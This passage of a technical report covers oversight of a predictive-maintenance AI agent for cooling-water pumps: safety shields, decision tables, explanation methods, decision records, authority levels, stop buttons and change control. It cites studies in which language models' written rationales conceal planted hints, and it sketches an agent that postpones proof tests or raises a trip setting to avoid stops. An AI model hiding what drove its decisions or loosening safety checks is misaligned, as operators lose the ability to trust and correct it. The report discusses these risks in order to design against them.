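Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their method. They consider it unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state, because the unsafe actions can't otherwise be identified. For the cooling-water pumps, the abstraction would have to specify how quickly a bearing can deteriorate, how long the standby pump can spend in the workshop and whether it can fail to start. These are harder to bound than the flow through a pipe. A strict abstraction would have to allow for either pump failing at any time, and then no shield could guarantee cooling.

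The alternative is to limit the probability of harm. The shield of Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. They prove that over n decisions the total chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most

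1 − (1 − λ)^n.

With a limit of 0.1% and one decision a week, the bound for a year is 1 − 0.999^52, or about 5%. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, always has access to the true state and always has an allowed action.

### The pump case as a decision table

Suppose the standby pump is in the workshop and the duty pump's vibration has risen. The model attributes the vibration to a leaking seal and estimates a 3% risk of failure in the coming week, which is above the threshold for replacing the seal. That risk alone would justify stopping the pump for repair now, but the maintenance policy forbids stopping the duty pump while the standby is out. A failure-mode rule also requires independent evidence of a seal leak, such as escaping water, because vibration alone cannot confirm one.

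The plant needs an order of precedence for such cases. A reasonable one is:

1. physical limits, because exceeding them can wreck the pump within minutes;
2. maintenance policy, because it protects the cooling of the whole plant;
3. failure-mode constraints, which concern this one pump;
4. the model's risk estimate.

Permissions apply to whatever action comes out, and settle whether the agent carries it out or passes it to a person.

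The order of the two rules does not matter here because both are prohibitions. The policy removes every action that stops the pump, and the failure-mode rule removes the seal replacement, so the same actions remain whichever rule is applied first. Order matters when one rule requires what another forbids. If the bearing temperature passes its limit, the physical limit requires a stop while the policy forbids one. The physical limit takes precedence, because a pump that destroys its bearing will soon stop cooling the plant too.

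The following table has this precedence built in. A dash means that the answer makes no difference.

| Row | Physical limit exceeded? | Standby ready? | Risk above threshold? | Cause confirmed? | Part in store? | Action | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Tell the operator to stop the pump | 16 |
| 2 | No | – | No | – | – | Leave it until the next review | 8 |
| 3 | No | – | Yes | No | – | Inspect the pump while it runs | 4 |
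| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | Keep it running and refer the case to the maintenance manager | 2 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Switch to the standby and order the part | 1 |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switch to the standby and draft the repair order | 1 |

The pump with the suspected seal leak falls under row 3. The agent drafts a work order to inspect the seal without stopping the pump, and a planner releases it. If the technician finds water escaping, that confirms the cause and the case moves to row 4, where the manager can decide whether to make an exception to the policy. In row 1, a separate safety function such as a temperature trip should stop the pump even if the agent has crashed.

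### Gaps and contradictions

Five yes/no conditions produce 2^5, or 32, possible cases. Each dash doubles the number of cases that a row covers, so row 1, with four dashes, covers 16. The last column adds up to 32, which suggests that the table is sound but doesn't prove it.

A program can check the table properly by listing all 32 cases and counting the rows that match each one. A case with no matching row is a gap, and a case with two matching rows that call for different actions is a contradiction. If the engineer forgot row 5, the table would give no action for a pump with a high risk and a confirmed cause when the standby is ready but the part is missing. If the engineer also put a dash under "Standby ready?" in row 6, row 4 would keep the pump running while row 6 would stop it for repair when the part is in store and the standby is out. With both errors, the column would still add up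 to 32, because the gap and the overlap cancel out.

Even 20 conditions give only about a million cases, which a computer can check quickly. Conditions whose answer is unknown are harder to handle. If the standby's status signal has failed, the agent can't determine whether the standby is ready, and software may silently treat the missing answer as "no" or, worse, as "yes". Allowing "unknown" as a third answer raises the number of cases from 32 to 243, and the engineer has to choose an action for each. The check also doesn't test whether an action is sensible, so a table that left the pump running in all 32 cases would pass.

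Contradictions are more likely when rules come from several sources. *KSPMI*, by Cao, Zanni-Merk and colleagues, describes a system that extracts rules from production data and adds others from engineers. A typical extracted rule links a sequence of events to the time of a later failure, for example between 3 and 8 time units after event A. Both kinds of rule use the terms of an ontology, a formal vocabulary of machines, events and the relations between them.

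Before adding an engineer's rule, the system compares it with each extracted rule. Two rules are redundant if they are identical, and they conflict if they have the same conditions but predict different failure times. One rule subsumes another if both predict the same failure and the only difference is that one has stricter conditions. If two rules conflict, the system deletes the extracted one, because it gives every engineer's rule the highest possible quality score. An engineer's outdated rule would therefore replace a correct rule extracted from recent data. The system also checks for conflicts only between rules with identical conditions, so it would miss the overlap between rows 4 and 6 in the faulty pump table.

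Cao and colleagues tested the system on 1,567 records from semiconductor production, 104 of them failures. They compared it with an earlier version that had no expert rules and didn't discard weak extracted ones. At the loosest setting for how often a pattern must occur, the share of failures found rose from 88.3% to 89.8%. At the two strictest settings, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms got slightly worse. The "expert" rules in this test were the best of the extracted rules, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an engineer's knowledge would add.

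### When the plant is not in the state the shield assumes

A shield applies its rules to the recorded state of the plant. If the CMMS lists the standby pump as ready but a mechanic has removed its coupling, the agent can stop the duty pump and cut off cooling without breaking any rules.

Scarbro and colleagues address this with conformal prediction. Their example is an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. The model outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if the rules allow it for every position in the set. For the pumps, conflicting signals might give the set {ready, out of service}, and the agent could not stop the duty pump until someone had checked the standby. In their case study, this kind of shield could reduce the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared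 with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

As with remaining useful life, the coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, and an agent's own decisions can violate this requirement. If the agent sends the standby for overhaul more often than the planners did, "out of service" becomes more common than it was in the calibration data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore estimates error rates separately for each true state, since these do not depend on how often the state occurs, and uses a confidence interval for each rate instead of a single figure.

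Accounting for uncertainty in the signal's error rate can change the agent's decision. Suppose a plant has 50 past checks of a standby pump that was out of service, and the status signal wrongly showed "ready" in two of them. Suppose also that the signal is always right when the pump is ready, and that the pump is out of service 5% of the time. If the error rate is 2 in 50, or 4%, there is a 0.21% chance that the pump is out of service when the signal shows "ready". But the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to 13.7%, and at that rate the chance is 0.72%. If the plant requires 99.5% certainty that the standby pump is ready before the agent stops the duty pump, the agent can stop it under the 4% estimate but not under the upper end of the interval.

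Scarbro and Mangal's method repeats this reasoning after every action and reading. It tracks all the probabilities consistent with the intervals and the history, and allows an action only if it passes under all of them. An exact calculation is intractable, so they use a somewhat wider range, which makes the shield more cautious. Even this was too slow for the largest of their test models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models, but it lacks the guarantee.

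The guarantee also no longer holds if the true error rates leave their intervals, as they might after someone replaces the status sensor. A shield could avoid relying on error rates by allowing for every state that could have produced the readings, but Scarbro and Mangal found that such a shield can be too cautious to use. At the plant, even one recorded false "ready" would prevent the agent from ever relying on the signal.

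### Missing rules, dead ends and the cost of waiting

Knowing the true state does not help if the rule is wrong. Suppose the plant fits a new impeller that raises the pump's minimum flow from 20 to 30 cubic metres per hour, but nobody updates the stored limit. The shield will permit a flow of 25, and every decision record will show that the agent complied. Errors in the model of the environment have similar effects. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break its rules if the model's structure differs from that of the real system. For example, a model of the two cooling-water pumps might leave out the switchboard that supplies both, and so omit the possibility that they stop together.

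Rules can also leave the agent with no allowed action. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues prevents this in advance, but only within its abstraction and only because it plans indefinitely far ahead. The shield of Scarbro and colleagues looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and they show that in some systems every action it allows eventually leads to a state with no allowed actions. Earlier methods always allowed at least one action because they compared each action with the safest one available, but even the safest may be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues prefer a fixed limit on risk and accept that the agent will sometimes have no allowed action.

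They suggest that autonomous operation should end in such a state, and that designers should measure how often it occurs before deployment. Handing over to a person is a good fallback for a weekly review, when a planner has days to respond, but a poor one if a bearing temperature is rising at three on a Sunday morning and nobody is in the control room. An agent that can change the state of equipment therefore needs a fallback that works without a person, at least until one arrives.

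Doing nothing can also cause harm, but a shield that checks only starts, stops and repairs doesn't account for it. The pump in row 4 has a confirmed leak and a 3% weekly risk of failure, and its standby will be away for six weeks. The chance that the pump fails before the standby returns is 1 − 0.97^6, or about 17%. If an unexpected loss of cooling costs $400,000, the expected loss is about $67,000. A planned stop at a quiet time might cost the plant $50,000 in lost production. The policy against stopping the pump would then cost more than it saves, though it's sensible in most weeks.

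Waiting should therefore be on the list of actions and have its own rules. For instance, the plant could require the maintenance manager to make a decision before the accumulated risk of waiting passes 10%. At 3% a week, the risk is 8.7% after three weeks and 11.5% after four, so the manager would have to decide by the end of the third week.

### Building the rules into the network

Decision tables and shields keep the rules outside the model, while neuro-symbolic methods combine a neural network and explicit logic in a single system. Hamilton and Ali (2025) review the field and argue for this approach in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*. They say that learned models tend to be more accurate than rules, but need many labelled failures, often do badly under new conditions and cannot explain their outputs. Rules are easy to explain but raise many false alarms and need constant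 tuning by experts. A combined system could learn from fewer failures, because the rules already contain some of what it would otherwise have to learn from data. Engineers could also use the rules as tests, since each violation indicates a fault in the model or in the rule.

Hamilton and Ali divide the methods into three types. In a nested system, one part works inside the other, as when a planning program calls a neural network to evaluate its options. In a cooperative system, the neural and symbolic parts learn from each other's errors in turn. A compiled system turns the rules into part of the network or of its training objective. They consider compiled systems the most promising type for maintenance.

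Compiling a rule requires a version of logic in which statements can be partly true, because a network learns through small adjustments. In one such logic, due to Łukasiewicz, the statement "if A then B" has the truth value

min(1, 1 − A + B),

where A and B lie between 0 and 1. Take the rule "if the standby is out, leave the duty pump running". Suppose the standby is certainly out, so that A = 1, and the network gives a value of 0.7 to leaving the pump running. The rule then has a truth value of 0.7, and training can penalise the missing 0.3. But if the network is only half sure that the standby is out, the value is min(1, 1 − 0.5 + 0.7) = 1. There is no penalty, although the pump may well be the plant's only source of cooling.

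Similar penalties can still improve a model. Hamilton and Ali describe a fault detector for chillers that was penalised during training for violating the laws of thermodynamics. On data from a real plant, it had 77.4% fewer false positives than the same type of network without the penalty, and its fault detection rate was 14% higher. Any output that violates these laws is an error because a real chiller cannot break them, whereas an agent can break a maintenance policy.

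Some compiled systems guarantee a property. Hamiltonian neural networks, for example, are structured so that their predictions conserve energy, but the basic version applies only to closed systems without friction, which excludes any real pump. Other systems place rules inside the network and give each one an adjustable weight. Engineers can read such a network more easily than an ordinary one, but training can reduce the weight of a rule that the data seem to contradict. This may be desirable for a rule of thumb about bearing noise, but it is unacceptable for a permit requirement.

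There is still little evidence for maintenance. Hamilton and Ali acknowledge that the field has few neuro-symbolic applications, and some of the methods they describe scale poorly as the number of objects and rules grows. Of the more than 3,000 studies in their review, only 18 mentioned ontologies or knowledge graphs, which store facts about equipment as a network of linked items. These counts are approximate because a small language model classified the 9,005 records returned by the search from their titles and abstracts. The model produced 4,273 labels for the field of application, which the reviewers merged by hand into 46. They accept that they may have missed relevant work.

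The review also outlines an untested neuro-symbolic maintenance agent. A neural network estimates the probability that a bearing will fail within the next 200 hours, and a separate reasoning step looks for the cause. A planner then schedules the work under explicit constraints, such as never shutting down two redundant pumps at once. The agent produces a human-readable plan with links to the rules and sensor readings behind it. Because the pump constraint is part of the planner, retraining the network cannot weaken it.

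## Designing decisions that people can inspect, override and change

A plan's links to rules and readings help a planner only if those rules and readings actually produced the decision. An agent can explain a decision with a model simple enough to read, a list of the rules that fired, or a second program that estimates which inputs mattered to a model too complex to read. Each method shows something different about the cause of the decision, and each can mislead.

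### Models that people can read

Suppose a model estimates the pump's weekly failure risk by starting at 0.2% and adding 0.9 percentage points for vibration, 0.1 for bearing temperature and 0.3 for the bearing's age, for a total of 1.5%. The planner can check every step and see what the model leaves out. If the pump has been drawing gritty water since Thursday, for example, she can see that no term covers it and that the true risk is probably higher.

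In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons is that people often have to combine a risk estimate with facts outside the database, which is hard if they can't see what the estimate already includes. Another is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the black box would make it unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a maintenance planner can't tell whether today's case is among the other 10%. Even when the two agree, they may be using different information. If old pumps tend to vibrate more, an explanation based on age could reproduce most of the warnings of a model that uses only vibration.

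In Rudin's experience, readable models often don't predict much worse than others when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

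A plant still has to choose among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a pump will fail this week, no method was reliably the best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to pick.

Maintenance data also aren't always tabular. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) acknowledges that simple models can match complex ones on well-structured data, but predicts a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the relationship is complex and the data are plentiful and varied. A raw vibration signal, with thousands of readings per second, is closer to the second case. An engineer can reduce the signal to a few meaningful numbers, such as the energy at the frequency at which a bearing's balls roll over a defect. A readable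 model may then do well, but only for the defects the engineer anticipated.

A readable model can still be wrong about the machine. If crews repaired most of the badly vibrating pumps before they failed, the model may give vibration too little weight, and the explanation the planner sees will be clear even though the estimate is wrong.

### Explanations made afterwards

SHAP, the most used method in the literature that *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) surveys, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Let f(S) be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, vibration v and temperature h, the share for vibration is

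φ_v = ½[f(v) − f(∅)] + ½[f(v, h) − f(h)].

Suppose the average risk is 0.5%, knowing only the vibration gives 1.5%, knowing only the temperature gives 0.7%, and knowing both gives 2.1%. Vibration then gets 1.2 percentage points and temperature gets 0.4, which add up to the 1.6-point difference between 0.5% and 2.1%.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, the shares don't generally show how the prediction would respond to a change in an input. Because the shares add up, people can mistake them for a list of causes. Suppose a model gives a pump a risk of 3% at 1,450 revolutions per minute, 2% at 1,500 and 1% at 1,550, against an average of 0.5%. At 1,500, speed gets a positive share of 1.5 points. An operator might conclude that the pump is running too fast and slow it down, which would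 raise the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the response more directly, by running the model repeatedly with different values of the input.

SHAP can also give different explanations for identical inputs. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) applies it to a neural network that predicts the remaining useful life of a simulated aircraft engine. SHAP needs substitute values for the inputs it leaves out, and the paper tests five kinds. With three of these, identical inputs never received identical explanations. A plant that uses SHAP should therefore store the explanation that the planner saw, since running the method again may produce a different one.

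Even a stable and exact attribution only describes how the model uses its inputs, which may differ from what causes the pump to fail. Bearing temperature depends on the bearing's condition and on room temperature, so a good model may give a lower risk estimate for the same bearing temperature when the room is hot. Room temperature then gets a negative attribution, although heat does not protect bearings. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses this kind of structure and concludes that attributions mislead unless the reader also knows what causes what.

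Rudin's critics accept that these accounts are approximate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that we rely on human experts even though they also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. An approximate explanation can still help a user predict how a system will respond to new inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares explanations to simplified scientific models, which are useful as long as people state their limits and test them.

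SHAP explanations are more useful to an engineer studying a model than to a planner who has to release a work order by noon. If SHAP suggests that the model relies on a sensor's serial number, the engineer can change the number and see whether the prediction changes. The planner usually has no time for such tests, so a readable model is better for her whenever it predicts about as well as one that needs SHAP to explain it.

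### When a rule base becomes unreadable

A rule trace records the last step of a decision exactly. It might show that the agent ordered an inspection because the risk was above the threshold and nobody had confirmed the cause. But it doesn't show why the model estimated the risk at 3%, or whether someone updated the entry "standby out of service" this morning or last month.

Traces also become harder to interpret as rules accumulate. For example, one rule calls for an inspection when vibration is high, another makes an exception for the first two hours after a start, and a third cancels the exception if the start followed a seal repair. Three rules are easy to follow, but the 118 rules in De Silva and colleagues' benchmark form 6,903 pairs that might interact, and an engineer who adds another rule has to know which existing rules can override it. Hamilton and Ali list the difficulty of updating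 a rule base as a weakness of rule-based systems.

Rules are easier to inspect when they are sorted by the action they affect. Someone who wants to know what can stop the pump may then have to read five rules instead of 118. Each rule also needs an owner, a stated reason and a review date, because engineers are reluctant to delete a rule whose purpose nobody remembers.

### A decision record for the pump

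The following record covers the suspected seal leak from the decision-table example, with the standby pump in the workshop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and trigger | P1-0412; weekly review, Monday 5 October 2026, 08:00 |
| Readings | Vibration 6.2 mm/s, bearing temperature 61 °C, flow 48 m³/h; all at 07:52 |
| Plant state | Standby out of service (CMMS entry of 2 October, 15:10); one seal in store (4 October, 17:30) |
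| Versions | Risk model 3.2; rule set 41; cost table 7 |
| Model output | Most likely cause: seal leak. Failure risk to 12 October: 3%. Remaining useful life, 90% interval: 10 to 70 days |
| Threshold | 0.26%, from a $3,000 seal repair, $150 for postponing it a week and $60,000 for a failure |
| Rule fired | Risk above threshold and cause unconfirmed: inspect while running |
| Rules that blocked an action | No planned work on the duty pump while the standby is out; no seal replacement without independent evidence of a leak |
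| Alternatives, in the model's order | 1. Replace the seal now (blocked by both rules). 2. Inspect while running (chosen). 3. Leave until the next review |
| Action and authority | Agent drafted an inspection order; only a planner may release it |
| Approval | Duty planner released the order unchanged at 09:20 |
| Outcome | 6 October, 10:40: technician found water escaping at the seal; agent referred the case to the maintenance manager |

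The record lets an engineer find a mistake the agent didn't detect. The $60,000 failure cost assumes the standby will start, but the standby was in the workshop. The threshold should have been about 0.04%, based on the $400,000 assumed earlier for an unexpected loss of cooling. Correcting the threshold wouldn't have changed the action at a risk of 3%, but it would have at 0.1%.

Published designs for decision records contain much the same fields. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical software, records the trigger, the information the agent had, the evidence, and the rules with their versions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds the exact input to the model and any preprocessing, which matter here because filtering the vibration signal differently could change the risk estimate.

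Ordinary logs tend to omit the alternatives to the chosen action. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision record with the log of a program that only admits or rejects requests, using six questions an auditor might ask. The decision record contained answers to all six questions, while the log contained answers to two. The score proves little because the questions and the design come from the same paper, but the gap makes sense because a program that receives a single request has no alternatives to record. With the ranked list above, an auditor can confirm that the agent took the highest-ranked action that the rules allowed, without running the model again.

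An auditor also has to know that nobody edited the records later. In some of the formats that *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reviews, each record contains a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from that record's contents. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

### Why a written rationale is not a record

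A language-model agent's explanation of why it recommended an inspection is another output of the model, and it may leave out what influenced the decision even if it reads fluently. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 language models multiple-choice questions with planted hints and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are what a planner would normally read.

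*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting reasoning into models' working text. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, disclosed the inserted reasoning in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible, but in only 5.1% when it was extreme. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports mismatches between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer.

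None of these experiments involved maintenance, and the rates vary too much between models to predict how a given agent will behave. But the same thing could easily happen at the plant. A technician's old note, "probably the seal again", might sway the diagnosis while the rationale mentions only the vibration. If the exact input were recorded, an engineer could find the note and run the model again without it.

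Even an accurate rationale from the model would lack the timestamps, versions and blocked alternatives. The software around the model should therefore write the record from the inputs and tool calls, and store the rationale as one more model output.

### Assigning authority levels

The authority level for an action should depend on the consequence of a mistake, whether the plant can undo it, and how much time there is to ask someone. These can be combined in a rough calculation. Let q be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, r the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer would catch, L the loss that remains after the plant has undone what it can, and w the cost of asking, including any delay. Approval is worthwhile when

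q·r·L > w.

Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and asking for approval costs $30 when there is no hurry. Asking then saves money on average if L, the loss from carrying out a wrong proposal, exceeds $600.

| Action | L | Benefit of approval (q·r·L) | Time available | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an inspection order | $10 of a planner's time | $0.50 | Days | Agent acts alone |
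| Order a $1,200 bearing | $180 return fee | $9 | Days | Agent acts alone, up to a monthly limit |
| Switch to the standby pump | $4,000, from a 1% chance of losing cooling | $200 | Hours | Agent acts after the operator approves |
| Stop the duty pump while the standby is out | $400,000 | $20,000 | Days, or minutes if the bearing overheats | Agent can only advise |

The monthly limit is there because mistakes can repeat. A faulty software update could make 200 healthy pumps look worn, and the return fees alone would come to $36,000.

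Better engineering can justify giving the agent more authority. If the control system starts the standby pump and confirms its flow before stopping the duty pump, an unnecessary switch might cost only $100. The benefit of requiring approval then falls to $5, so the agent could make the switch alone.

Urgency is a poor reason to give an agent wide discretion. When a bearing overheats, there may be no time to ask anyone, so w is very large and the formula favours acting without approval. But engineers should plan for that case in advance with a narrow safety function, such as a temperature trip with a fixed limit. Where a mistake could injure someone, a rule has to set the agent's authority level, just as it sets the limit for repairs.

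People should assign these levels in advance instead of leaving the agent to judge each case. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes an agent that checks its own intended actions against rules. In one scenario, the agent proceeds because retrieving sales data is read-only and has no irreversible effects. That judgment is easy, but an agent that reasons the same way about closing a valve could be wrong about which effects are reversible. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) advises manufacturers to start with draft recommendations and work orders, and to automate more only after validating the controls and risks.

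### Approval, override and silence

An approval applies to the plant as it was when the person gave it. If the operator approves a switch to the standby pump at 09:00 and a mechanic isolates that pump at 09:30, the agent must not make the switch at 10:00. The software should check the rules again immediately before acting, and each approval needs an expiry time.

An override should include a reason, preferably from a short list with room for a comment. "Sensor loose", "wrong failure mode" and "no crew until Thursday" all stop the same work order but need different corrections. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent labels a fault in an air handler. It scores a faulty sensor at 0.91 and a failed damper linkage at 0.84. The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor because its source excludes that serial number, and adds evidence that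 replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, and the reviewer authorises the linkage label. The record keeps both scores and each reason, so a later reader can see what the reviewer changed.

For each action, the plant has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. An unanswered inspection order can go to a deputy after a day and to the maintenance manager after two. An unanswered request to switch pumps should expire, since the operator may not have seen it, and the agent should raise an alarm if the reason for the request persists. The agent should never treat silence as approval for a change to equipment. People may also approve requests without looking at them, a problem discussed later with the evidence on how people use machine advice.

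### Stopping the agent and going back

An engineer who distrusts the agent should be able to stop it without stopping the pump. The agent's stop button should block new commands, cancel queued ones and withdraw its access to the CMMS, while the pump continues under its ordinary controls. The button must work even if the agent has frozen, so it should be implemented in the control system and the access settings, outside the agent's own software.

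A stop is difficult to handle halfway through an action. If it takes effect after the duty pump has shut down but before the standby has started, the plant has no cooling. The control system should therefore run the whole switching sequence once the agent has requested it, and have a defined safe state for every step. That state is the duty pump running until the standby's flow is confirmed, and the standby running after that. "Off" is rarely the safe state for a cooling-water pump, although a temperature trip may still have to shut it down to save the bearing.

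Returning to an earlier version corrects the agent's future decisions but does not undo the parts orders and work cancellations it has already made. The plant should restore the model, rules, thresholds and prompts together, because a threshold chosen for model 3.2 may be wrong for model 3.1. If model 3.2 ran for nine days before anyone found a fault in it, the engineer can search the decision records for that version and review each case, starting with the pumps on which the agent took no action.

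### Changing rules, models and prompts

The person authorized to relax a rule should also approve permanent changes to it. For maintenance policy, this could be the maintenance manager. Data scientists may build a new risk model, but the reliability engineer should decide whether the plant uses it. A second person should check every change, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit the agent's rules, model, prompts or authority levels.

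Prompts need the same control as rules. Adding "treat seal leaks as urgent" to a language model's instructions changes maintenance policy, even though it looks like a change of wording. A supplier can also replace the language model behind an agent, so the plant should stay on a fixed version where possible and repeat its tests when the supplier withdraws that version.

Engineers can test a change by running the new version on stored inputs from past cases and listing the decisions that differ. Suppose 24 out of 1,000 differ, and the new version adds an inspection in 15 of them and drops an inspection in the other nine. An engineer can read all 24 in an afternoon and should begin with the nine dropped inspections. The agreement rate alone, 97.6%, would not distinguish them from the added ones. The test set should also include every past incident and some invented cases that the plant's history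 doesn't contain, such as a missing standby signal.

A replay shows what the new version would have decided, but not what would have happened next, especially where a repair hid whether the equipment would have failed. It is therefore sensible to run the new version alongside the old one for some weeks without letting it act, and to compare its predictions with what technicians find.

Tests of language models need repeated runs because the same input can produce different outputs. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

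### Why overrides are poor training data

Retraining the model automatically whenever a planner rejects a proposal can make it miss real faults, because some rejections have nothing to do with whether the warning was correct. Suppose a planner rejects 20 of 50 proposed repairs, eight because a sensor was loose and 12 because the crew was busy. If the software labels all 20 as false alarms, the model is trained as if 40% of its warnings were wrong, although the rejections are evidence of that for only 16%. It then warns less often about pumps that are wearing out. The planner has fewer proposals to reject, so overrides fall and the model appears to have improved until the pumps fail months later.

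Approvals can entrench mistakes as well. If the planner approves nearly everything, the model receives her agreement as confirmation of its own errors.

An override is better treated as a reason to investigate. The training label should come from what the technician found, and the retrained model should go through the same tests as any other change. In the air-handler example, the reviewer's decision settles the label for one unit, but its status as a precedent remains "pending_gate", so it doesn't automatically guide later cases. Maldeniya recommends tracking manual interventions, causes of delay and post-maintenance findings against a baseline. These records would show that the planner's 12 rejections for lack of crew are a scheduling problem, which can be addressed by giving the agent access to the crew's calendar, without changing its risk model.

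## What safety standards and law require

The plant chooses the limits on the agent discussed so far, but others come from outside, and not all of them are binding. The plant must obey the law, while government guidance is only advice. Technical standards are voluntary, but a regulator may use them to judge good practice, and some laws reward companies for following them.

### Why engineers keep a trip separate

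Suppose an overheated pump bearing could start a fire and injure someone. An alarm sounds at 80 °C so that the operator can act, and a trip stops the pump at 95 °C. The trip is a safety function. Two international standards cover electronic systems that perform such functions. IEC 61508 applies to industry in general, and IEC 61511 applies to process plants such as chemical works. Neither is law, but HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, recognises IEC 61511 in its *Discipline guidance* as relevant good practice when it assesses whether a process plant complies with the law.

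The standards use four safety integrity levels, based on how much a safety function has to reduce a risk. A trip that rarely has to act is rated by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. This must be below 10% at level 1 and below 1% at level 2.

If a bearing overheats once a year, an operator responding to an alarm may prevent damage, and so may an automatic trip. HSE's *Control systems* gives 10% as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. If the trip fails on 1% of demands, both safeguards fail about once in 1,000 years. This assumes that the alarm and the trip fail independently. If both use the same temperature sensor, and that sensor causes half of the trip's failures, both safeguards fail about once in 180 years, because a stuck sensor disables both. HSE therefore expects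 protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and lists wiring, power supplies and maintenance staff among the things they might share.

A maintenance agent belongs on the control side. For a system without a safety-related design, HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Even without access to the trip, the agent can endanger people. If it leaves worn bearings in service and overheatings rise from one a year to three, the trip has to act three times as often, and an overheating that it fails to stop becomes likely about once in 330 years. HSE expects designers to take account of failures in ordinary systems that place more demands on the safety system.

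### Postponing a test, bypassing an alarm, moving a setting

Like the standby pump, a trip can fail unnoticed, so a technician carries out a proof test, for example by heating the sensor and checking that the pump stops. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure grows until someone finds and repairs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that only a test reveals and τ the time between tests. Just before a test, the chance that the trip has already failed is about λτ. Just after one it is close to zero, so the average is

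PFD ≈ λτ/2.

With one such failure every 50 years and a test every year, this gives 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%. The table shows what happens if an agent postpones the test by a year or bypasses the alarm.

| State of the protection | Overheatings that reach the trip | Chance that the trip fails | Unstopped overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on, trip tested every year | One in 10 years | 1% | Once in 1,000 years |
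| Test postponed by a year | One in 10 years | 2% | Once in 500 years |
| Alarm bypassed | One a year | 1% | Once in 100 years |
| Both | One a year | 2% | Once in 50 years |

A model trained on past work orders is likely to undervalue the proof test, because about 98% of yearly tests would find nothing wrong. The pump's vibration and temperature readings wouldn't reveal a failed trip either. The test interval is an assumption in the calculation that justified the trip, and HSE's model text for safety reports bases that interval on the safety integrity level in the design. Postponing the test therefore needs approval from the engineer responsible for the trip, and the maintenance manager can't authorize it alone.

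A technician can complete a work order without testing the whole trip. If the technician feeds an electrical signal into the trip's logic instead of heating the sensor, the sensor isn't tested. If 20% of the dangerous failures occur in the sensor and nobody checks it for ten years, the average chance of failure over that period is about 2.8% instead of 1%, even though the CMMS records a test every year.

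HSE accepts temporary suppression of an alarm, provided that controls return the alarm to service when it is relevant again. HSE also warns that the alarm and the operator count as part of a safety-related system if the plant claims that they fail less than 10% of the time. The agent could reasonably list alarms that sound often and seldom lead to a repair, but a person should decide which ones to suppress and for how long.

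A change to the trip setting is harder to detect by testing. Suppose the bearing becomes dangerous at 110 °C, its temperature rises by 5 °C a minute, and the pump takes two minutes to stop. A trip at 95 °C leaves three minutes to stop the pump, but a trip at 105 °C leaves only one. The higher setting would act too late, even though the trip would pass every proof test. An agent trained to avoid unnecessary stops would tend to raise the setting, because most stops at 95 °C would prove unnecessary. HSE counts parameter settings as software, and the IEC 61508 lifecycle covers modifications as well as the original design, so a new setting requires reassessing the hazard.

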